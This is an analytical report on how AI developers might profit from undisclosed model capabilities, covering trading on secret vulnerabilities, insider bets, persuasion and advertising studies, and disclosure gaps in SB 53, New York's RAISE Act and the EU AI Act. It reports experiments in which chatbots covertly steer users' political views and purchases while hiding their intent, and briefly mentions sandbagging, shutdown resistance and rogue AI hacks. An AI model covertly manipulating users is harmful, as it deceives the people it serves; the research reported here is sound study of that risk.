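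Corvane itself would have much more freedom, because misappropriation means deceiving the owner of a secret and Corvane owns its findings. In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and took them to Muddy Waters, an investment firm, before telling the manufacturer. Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude's shares and published the claims, and the shares fell about 5% that day. MedSec's pay depended partly on the bet's profit. St. Jude sued, accusing the firms of making false statements to lower its share price. US regulators later confirmed that some of St. Jude's equipment had security flaws.

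A developer would have less freedom if it had found a flaw in code that a customer had shared in confidence, or if officials had told it privately when they would issue a warning, because that information would belong to someone else.

The CFTC applies similar rules to Bitcoin futures. Its rule against fraud covers misappropriation but generally lets companies trade on their own information, as a grain merchant does when hedging a crop. Exchange-traded funds that hold Bitcoin count as securities, so the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules apply to them. A separate 2010 law forbids government employees to trade futures on non-public government information, including a weakness they hear about through a confidential channel.

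### Bets on release dates

Prediction markets give AI company staff another way to profit from secrets. Traders on these markets buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract on a new model's release by Friday costs 20 cents, an employee who knows the launch is on Thursday could buy 50,000 contracts for $10,000 and collect $50,000.

Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee who had used confidential information in connection with prediction markets. The data company Unusual Whales had flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider bets on OpenAI events, including the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet about $309,000 on the correct outcome. Some of those accounts may have belonged to lucky newcomers or people who had read public clues. To tell the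 difference, an investigator would need to know how many new accounts had bet on the wrong dates and who owned the winning ones.

In December 2025, observers similarly suspected that a Google employee owned an account on the prediction market Polymarket. The account made about $1 million by predicting Google's list of most-searched people, after winning about $150,000 on a Gemini model's release date. The winning bets were not enough to establish who owned it.

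The CFTC treats many prediction-market contracts as financial derivatives, so an employee who bets on an employer's secret can commit misappropriation there too. A developer that bet on its own launch could decide the result by moving the date, which might break rules against manipulation, though it would not be stealing its own information. The developer's interests usually conflict with those of employees who bet, because if the contract price jumps from 20 to 60 cents, rivals learn that a launch is probably near.

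### Whether to restrict the research

The NSA is considering stricter controls on AI research into code-breaking. Reuters' sources said the agency might require security clearances for sensitive work, demand a first look at significant findings and limit what customers can do with commercial models. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements. OpenAI's Sam Altman supports a strong government role and said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

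The best argument for restrictions is that replacing old cryptography takes years, while an attacker might use a new method as soon as it leaks. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. Restricting access to a particular attack could therefore give defenders more time. It would also leave fewer people able to trade on the secret.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued in Fortune for careful disclosure without slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement cited her argument, which suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI dislike a long pause even if they agreed to a temporary one. Geo News quotes security researcher Christopher Soghoian as saying, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had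 already set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry leaders and independent experts also think research controls would harm national security.

The cryptographer Matthew Green made a related argument in July, which Willison (2026) quotes. He thought this was an unusually good time for AI to get better at breaking codes, because the world was choosing and adopting new ones. Researchers can easily reject a weak method now, but if they found the weakness after everyone had adopted it, everyone would have to switch again.

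Goldwasser's position is more convincing than the case for a general halt. Researchers can keep one attack secret while defenders prepare and continue looking for others. But careful disclosure has to give defenders enough information to act. Soghoian worries that people who do not know which methods are weak will panic and rush expensive upgrades that could disrupt important systems.

He also points out that the NSA may have a reason to keep weaknesses secret, because breaking codes is part of its job. A company that reports a finding only to the NSA could be relying on an agency that benefits from keeping it secret. There is no evidence that the NSA held back these findings to exploit them, and it issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected. A rule giving the NSA the first look at such findings would be safer if it also required the agency to tell the officials responsible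 for protecting civilian systems.

Restrictions could also make AI evaluations less reliable. Anthropic and OpenAI said they tested their models' cryptographic abilities partly to learn what the models could do before releasing them. If a pause stopped those tests, or only people with clearances could run them, foreign or uncleared evaluators would have little basis for judging one of a model's most dangerous abilities.

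## Persuasion, advertising and what developers choose to measure

Persuasion can make money for years in a product that millions of people use, whereas a secret trading method loses its value once rivals copy it, and a software flaw once someone fixes it. A developer that relies on persuasion can offer the product openly and only has to avoid publishing how good the model is at changing what people do.

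Suppose a developer called Corvane charges $20 a month for its assistant and 5% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber then stays 20 months and pays $400. If the assistant talks one in ten of the people who try to cancel out of leaving, cancellations fall to 4.5% a month and the average subscriber pays about $444. Corvane might gain that extra 11% by changing a few lines of the assistant's instructions. An outside tester could notice the assistant pleading with people to stay, but could not tell how many stayed because of it.

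Advertising makes complete secrecy harder. Advertisers want evidence that their money brings in customers, so a developer that sells ads has a reason to promote its results to them. It has much less reason to share those results with safety evaluators, or with users, who trust the assistant's advice partly because they think it is impartial.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

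The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In a later experiment, 19 professional canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the AI moved it by 5.9 points more.

The last experiment measured how much money people donated. Its 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. This is better evidence that a model can make money than a change in stated opinion, although people may give away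 a small bonus more easily than their savings.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. An evaluator who limits the length of a model's replies could therefore seriously underestimate how persuasive the model is.

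Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Such fading matters a great deal to a political campaign that starts early, but less to a shop, which needs to persuade a customer only until the customer pays.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

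People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a particular subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

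For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant. At the end, each person in one of those groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, these effects would have been worth about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

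One problem was that the assistant had few opportunities to persuade. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it come up, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But more opportunities might not have helped much. Users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Passing remarks are probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

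The covert messages also led users to rate the assistant as more biased and made them slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. The differences were only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale, but losing even a few customers could cost a subscription business more than it gained from changing a few political opinions.

These results give good reason to doubt that a developer could easily swing an election in secret. A determined company might do better by training a model to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not try, or by having it bring up politics more often, though users would be more likely to notice that.

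### Chatbots that steer shoppers

A shopping assistant has far more opportunities, because shoppers themselves ask for recommendations. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book they could keep. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the others on average. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading AI models.

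| How the researchers promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade subtly and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

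The last column shows what share of the books each participant named as promoted actually were, averaged across participants, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero. The difference between labelled and unlabelled persuasion in the middle column was small enough to be due to chance, so a label seems to give shoppers little protection.

The chatbots changed which book people chose, but did not make them want a book more. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, with no clear difference between groups. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can change which product people buy, but much weaker evidence that it can get them to buy something when they otherwise would have bought nothing.

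Redirecting purchases could still be lucrative. Suppose Corvane's assistant helps with 10 million purchases a month and sellers pay Corvane $1 whenever a customer picks a sponsored product. At the rates in the experiment, Corvane would earn about $2.7 million a month by listing sponsored products first, $4.1 million by persuading people subtly and $5.6 million by persuading them while labeling the products as sponsored. Real shoppers spending their own money would probably be harder to influence.

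In this example, Corvane earns more by labelling its persuasion than by disguising it. It can honestly tell customers who pays for a recommendation and still not tell an evaluator how well the recommendations work.

### Which developers test for persuasion

OpenAI used to publish ratings of how persuasive its models were. In December 2023 it introduced the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy under which it later assessed Astra's hacking. Under that version, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and models' ability to act on their own. In February 2025 the company rated GPT-4.5 "medium" for persuasion. In one test, the model tried to talk another AI, which was playing a person with $100, into giving it money.

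Two months later OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the risk of harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework concludes that persuasion does not meet these five conditions but does not explain which ones it fails.

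The experiments with debaters and canvassers confirm that persuasion can be measured. It arguably also counts as new, because the framework includes harms that were previously possible only at a smaller scale or higher cost. It is more likely to fall short on severity, because a chatbot that sells people the wrong book does far less damage than a biological weapon, and a political campaign usually gives its opponents time to respond.

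These are reasonable grounds for leaving persuasion off the main list. But the framework also has a second list, research categories, for capabilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet the conditions. OpenAI put nuclear weapons and sandbagging on that list, but not persuasion.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle persuasion through rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It adds that the company continues to study its models' persuasive abilities, but it commits the company to publishing capability evaluations only for tracked categories, which do not include persuasion. Since April 2025, OpenAI has therefore been able to measure persuasion without any commitment under the framework to report the results. The listed measures deal mainly with politics and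 misuse by customers, so they would reveal little about how well OpenAI's own products sell things.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected strongly to the removal of persuasion, but noted that other developers' frameworks also left it out. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained to his followers that the new version also no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose, such as sales.

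Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025 by adding a "harmful manipulation" category to its Frontier Safety Framework. The category covers the misuse of a model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts", according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). It remained in version 3.1, published in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

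Google DeepMind (2026) also described experiments in which researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly gave them material without AI, a chatbot that steered them without being explicitly told to manipulate, or a chatbot that was explicitly told to. Afterwards the researchers measured participants' attitudes and behaviour. They distinguish efficacy, which is how well a model changes minds, from propensity, which is how often it tries manipulative tactics. A model with a low propensity could still be very effective if someone told it to manipulate people, so a test of its ordinary behaviour might miss the danger.

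Google calls its threshold for manipulation exploratory. The threshold concerns misuse in high-stakes situations, which limits what the tests will reveal about advertising. Google could test for that misuse without measuring how well its Gemini assistant sells everyday products such as shoes.

Other developers have treated persuasion mostly as a research topic. In a comparison Anthropic published in 2024, people found arguments by Claude 3 Opus about as persuasive as arguments by human writers. Meta's first safety framework, from February 2025, covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI acknowledged that this framework influenced its own five conditions.

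OpenAI's more recent system cards follow its shorter list. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported levels for hacking, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists seven important points, none about persuasion. The card also reports tests of whether the model encourages emotional reliance in users under 18. Those tests matter for a product that could profit from attachment, but they measure whether the model follows OpenAI's rules, not how strongly it could influence someone.

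The list may change again. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company was responding to Astra's hacking ability and the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Advertising and OpenAI's motives

In January 2026, nine months after dropping persuasion from its framework, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. It began showing them to some American users in February. Sam Altman had called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as a last resort.

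The order of events could suggest that OpenAI stopped reporting on persuasion because it planned to profit from it. Before the change, in December 2024, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Financial Times that the company was considering advertising but had no active plans. A company that expected to sell ads might well have preferred not to publish a rising persuasion score every few months.

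But the ad format OpenAI chose does not depend much on a persuasive model. The company said it would put labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers and would not let advertisers influence the answers. This is closer to the neutral placement in the book experiment, which had little effect, than to a chatbot that argues for a product. The motive would be stronger if OpenAI later let sponsors influence what ChatGPT recommends.

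A comparison with other developers also counts against the suspicion. Google earned about $265 billion from advertising in 2024, roughly three-quarters of its parent company's revenue, and added a manipulation category in 2025. Anthropic, which promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, had no persuasion category when OpenAI removed its own. If advertising income decided what developers test, Google should have been among the last to add such a category. However, Google's definition covers little ordinary selling, which weakens the comparison.

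Meta had perhaps the strongest motive to avoid measuring persuasion. It earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024, nearly 98% of its revenue, and in December 2025 it began using people's conversations with its AI to choose which ads to show them. Its first frontier AI framework did not mention persuasion as a risk to track. But Meta wrote that framework around catastrophic harm, and companies that sold no ads listed similar risks in theirs.

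OpenAI also had practical reasons for the change. It was releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up. A convincing test of persuasion needs hundreds or thousands of people, while a computer can grade a hacking task overnight. Hacking and biological weapons were also more urgent, and the company's later experience with Astra supports that judgement.

The evidence therefore does not show that OpenAI removed the category to protect advertising income. The removal also has not stopped officials from learning how persuasive chatbots can be in conversation. Several of the researchers who tested AI against expert persuaders work at Britain's AI Security Institute, and their tests included OpenAI's models. Outsiders know much less about how persuasive the models are inside the products that make money.

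### What product experiments would reveal

Outsiders can look for persuasion because it has to appear in what a chatbot says. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors regularly send a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers become more political. An auditor could do the same with shopping questions and count how often the chatbot recommends a sponsor. These checks can detect attempts to persuade, but they cannot measure how many people change their minds.

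Developers can measure that with their own customers. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users one of two versions of a product and compares what they do. A conversion experiment is an A/B test that counts how many users do something that makes the company money, such as buying a product or renewing a subscription.

These experiments can detect effects too small for a laboratory study to find. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had already voted. Using public voting records, researchers found that these users were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than users who saw no reminder, which adds up to many votes across tens of millions of people. A laboratory experiment with 1,000 people in each group could not have found this effect, because chance alone would typically shift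 the difference by about 2 points.

A regulator could ask Corvane for the results of its conversion experiments, including how many users saw each version, what they bought and whether they later asked for refunds or cancelled. Corvane could also use its logs to count how often users give the assistant a chance to sell something. The study of covert political persuasion needed a specially built assistant to collect this kind of information, and its participants were paid and knew they were in a study. Corvane would have the same information about people using its product for their own reasons.

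Corvane's records of how it trained the model might be the most revealing. If the company rewarded the model whenever a customer made a purchase, the model could become steadily more persuasive without anyone there intending it.

A better assistant can raise sales by helping people find things they want, so higher sales do not necessarily mean manipulation. The book experiment suggests a test. If Corvane chose at random which of several similar products to treat as sponsored, those products would be no better for customers on average than the others, so any extra sales would come from steering. Refunds would also help separate steering from useful recommendations. After the researchers in the book experiment revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot.

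Companies can also misread their own experiments. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that A/B tests had suggested users liked the new version, though some expert testers had felt the model seemed slightly off. The company had no specific evaluation for flattery. A regulator who saw only the A/B tests would probably have made the same mistake.

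Product experiments also measure only the versions a company has tried. If Corvane's assistant sells politely, the company's records will not show how persuasive the same model could be with aggressive instructions, so a regulator would still need laboratory tests to estimate the upper limit. Still, Corvane could not avoid creating these records as easily as it could decline to run a formal evaluation of trading, because it would have to tell advertisers how many customers their spending had brought in.

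## What current rules would make a developer reveal

A company's records help outsiders only if a rule makes the company hand them over. Suppose Corvane now sells $3 billion of subscriptions to its assistant each year. It keeps a stronger model private, and its affiliate, Corvane Capital, makes another $2 billion a year trading commodity futures on that model's advice. Both models are large enough for the new AI laws to apply. Under these laws, officials would learn a good deal about the assistant but very little about the stronger model.

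| Rules | In force | What Corvane must report about the assistant | What it must report about the trading model | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A public report by the day of release | A confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same | The same, if Corvane develops or runs the model in New York | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
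| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | A detailed report to the European Commission by the day of release | Probably nothing specific to the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US government testing | August 2026 | Up to 30 days of early access, if Corvane volunteers | Nothing | None |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Nothing, because Corvane did not sign | Nothing | None |

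### California

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) contains the full text. The law covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting their affiliates' revenue. Because affiliates count, a developer with few customers could cross that line through trading income alone. The law applies to models with broad training data and many possible uses, so it would not cover a model trained only on market prices. Corvane's trading model began as a general one, so the law probably still covers it.

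A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model. The report gives the model's intended uses and summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so Corvane must publish a report on its assistant but not on a model it keeps to itself.

The law does not specify whether a company under the same ownership, such as Corvane Capital, is a third party. If it is, Corvane would be deploying the model by giving it to Corvane Capital and would have to publish the model's intended uses. Corvane could black out "trading commodity futures" as a trade secret, but it would have to describe what kind of information it had removed and why, as far as it could without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. Even a vague notice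 would alert readers to an unreleased model with a secret purpose. Corvane could avoid this disclosure by running the model on its own computers and sending the affiliate only buy and sell orders.

SB 53 also covers internal use. The safety framework that a large developer must publish has to explain how it manages catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot request these summaries, and the office must limit access to staff who need them. The right to redact trade secrets applies only to documents that a developer publishes, but Corvane has little need to redact the summary because it decides what goes into it.

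A developer could leave trading out of an honest summary of catastrophic risk, because winning money from other traders is not among the actions the definition covers. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape human control, or commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

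Other profitable abilities could fall outside the definition too. If Corvane's model found zero-days and the company's staff sold them to a broker, the model would not be attacking anyone without human oversight. A chatbot that steered shoppers to sponsored products would not be stealing from them. Even a trading disaster might not count, because market manipulation is not on the list of crimes and the law excludes losses in share value from property damage. A prosecutor might argue, though, that some manipulation is theft by false pretence, which is on the list.

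A law about catastrophes can reasonably ignore ordinary profits, but SB 53's threshold is high enough to exclude serious events as well. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the 2026 hack by OpenAI's models. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but most of the listed types involve death, injury or catastrophic harm.

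The quarterly summary could still lead officials to the trading model by accident. If Corvane tested that model for hacking or loss of control, the summary might show that the company had a more capable model than its assistant. Officials would then have a reason to ask what the model was for, although Corvane could give a brief answer.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why officials might never ask such questions. They cannot ask about a model they do not know exists, and SB 53 gives them summaries without the underlying test results or an independent way to check them. The law refers to models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company but does not define the word. Developers also decide when they have changed a model enough to update their disclosures. Corvane might retrain its trading model every night, so a summary written in January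 could be badly out of date by March even if no single change seemed important.

A developer can break the law by failing to follow its own safety framework, so some voluntary promises become binding. If Corvane promised in its framework to run hacking tests on every internal model, it could not legally skip them for the trading model. But Corvane writes the framework and can promise less. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Corvane could not lie about how dangerous its models were, but this rule would not require it to disclose how much money they made.

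The maximum fine of $1 million is less than Corvane Capital earns in five hours. Amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The August 2025 draft contained a section headed "Internal use assessment publication", according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025). The final law replaces publication with confidential summaries. That change protects developers' secrets but prevents outside researchers from noticing what a summary leaves out.

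Employees could disclose some of what a developer does not. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general. Other employees can report violations under California's general whistleblower law. But a Corvane researcher who objected only to the secrecy of the trading would have no violation to report.

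*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law relies on companies to manage and disclose risks and on government to check their claims, but the study concludes that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation system. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), two other California laws deal with AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations by 16 November on mandatory outside verification and on auditors who would work inside AI companies.

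### New York

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The text of the amendments, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same definitions of deployment and catastrophic risk as California's law, and the same exclusion for falls in share prices. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

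The act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If Corvane trained and ran its trading model in California and sent orders to an exchange in Chicago, the act would not require it to report the model to New York.

A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a model in the state. The statement lists the names under which the company does business, its offices and, if it is private, everyone who owns at least 5% of it. Officials would therefore learn who owns Corvane but not necessarily what else Corvane owns. Kwon and Casper consider registration useful for identifying developers but note that it does not reveal their internal models.

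New York could ask developers for more information without passing another law. The act places its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, and allows the office to consider extra reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. For example, the office could ask each developer to list its most capable internal models and what they are for. It can also share summaries of internal risk with other government agencies. California's law doesn't provide for sharing these summaries, although it does let officials share incident reports and reports from employees.

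Illinois has also enacted a law on advanced AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers, The Next Web reported. If Corvane's worldwide turnover were $5 billion, the largest fine would be $150 million, or almost four weeks of trading profit. That is a much better deterrent than California's fine, which equals five hours of trading profit.

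Developers can comply with the EU rules by following the code of practice. Those who follow it give the European Commission a report on a powerful model's capabilities, test results and expected uses by the time they put the model on the market. They may remove commercial secrets from the public summary but not from the Commission's copy. European officials would therefore see considerably more about the assistant than American officials would.

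It is less clear whether the Act covers the trading model. The Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the market and to AI systems, which are models combined with the software needed to use them. These can include systems a company builds for its own use. Kwon and Casper connect the two using Recital 97, an explanatory passage. Under it, a developer that builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service has placed the model on the market. They conclude that the Act would cover most internal models in regular use.

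However, Recital 97 also makes an exception for models that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Trading with Corvane's own money fits this exception well. Kwon and Casper's conclusion is more convincing for an internal programming model that helps build the assistant. If Corvane supplied the model to its affiliate, a separate company in Frankfurt, the Commission could argue that the model was on the market.

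If the trading model falls outside these duties, the Commission would mainly see Corvane's general safety framework, which Kwon and Casper call a high-level description. Even a full report on the model would concentrate on the code's four main dangers: weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Officials would have more reason to ask about persuasion than they do under California's definition, but trading is not on the list. A trading model might qualify as a wider risk to society if it were large enough to destabilise a market, but probably not if it quietly made $2 billion.

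### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

The US government relies on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up classified tests and early access for models with advanced hacking abilities, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days. Neither limit would affect Corvane, because the trading model has no release date.

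According to the Center for American Progress, the August framework for these tests covers general-purpose models at least as capable as today's most advanced ones. The trading model might meet that description, but the framework's exact terms have not been published. In September a coalition asked the administration to release the framework so that Congress could use it when writing laws (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

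The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has separate agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The new agreements are meant for testing models before release, so they too could miss Corvane's trading model.

The accord of 29 September might reveal more because its audits can take place before a launch. Six companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the administration's AI task force that each company would set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. Dates for control standards and board reviews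 follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

An auditor with access to the whole company could find a trading model that a pre-release evaluator would miss. But the companies are hiring their auditors before the standards are due, and an auditor hired to monitor safety may have no reason to examine profits. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there is no penalty for missing the deadlines. Corvane did not sign the accord and would have no obligations under it. This could change if the White House made the commitments binding, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports it was considering.

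### What developers could disclose about internal models

The laws let developers decide what to include in their reports on internal use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a list of questions about models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance that developers would answer every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The public would get a general summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would receive sensitive details in confidence.

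One of their four priority questions is a broad one about how far internal models differ from public ones in relevant domains. Corvane would have to mention trading if it considered finance a relevant domain. Another question, outside the top four, is what share of the company's internal computing goes to internal models. An unexpectedly high figure could lead an evaluator to ask what the computing was for.

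But Charnock and colleagues' definition of an internally deployed model could exclude Corvane's. It covers models that do privileged work, such as AI research, producing training data and maintaining the company's core systems. It leaves out trading because they are mainly concerned with AI that speeds up its own development or misuses its access to sensitive systems. They also considered asking for the total number of internal deployments but gave it a lower priority. If a developer profits from a secret model, a complete list of its internal models might be more useful than detailed answers about the ones it chooses to mention.

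Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written record could embarrass them later. This is plausible for a company describing its programming assistant, but less convincing for Corvane, which earns $2 billion a year from something an accurate report could expose.

### What Anthropic revealed about Model 2

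Anthropic has published information about an internal model it does not plan to sell. Its August 2026 risk report described an unreleased system called Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than its Mythos models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for programming, agentic work and generating data. They saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but the gain was smaller than from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release.

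SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish any of this, because Anthropic had not made Model 2 available to third parties. In the report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. It was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests could no longer measure increases in capability. A company that only wanted to look safe would have had little reason to volunteer this information.

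The disclosure answers some of the questions Charnock and colleagues propose, mainly what the model is for and roughly how it compares with others, but it does not give outsiders a precise measure of what Model 2 can do. "Noticeable improvement" is a general impression, and even Anthropic may not know the size of the difference once the tests stop distinguishing between models. Axios' account mentions no tests of trading or persuasion.

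The description of the model's uses is also broad. "Agentic work" means tasks the model carries out with some independence, which could include anything from fixing software to trading futures. There is no sign that Anthropic uses Model 2 to trade. But if Corvane described its model in the same words, the description would be true and an evaluator would not learn about the trading.

### If the developer is listed

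Corvane would probably have to reveal more about its trading if it were listed on a US stock market than the AI laws require. US-listed companies publish audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter. They must generally report a line of business separately if managers review its results and it brings in at least 10% of revenue. Corvane Capital brings in 40%. The company would also have to explain what had driven its results and describe any known trend likely to change them. If the profit depended on a single AI model, investors would probably need to know that too.

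Corvane would not have to explain how the model picks trades. It could describe the business as "quantitative trading in commodity futures" and black out immaterial commercial secrets in the contracts it files. An AI official who read the accounts would still have good reason to ask whether the company was using an undisclosed model.

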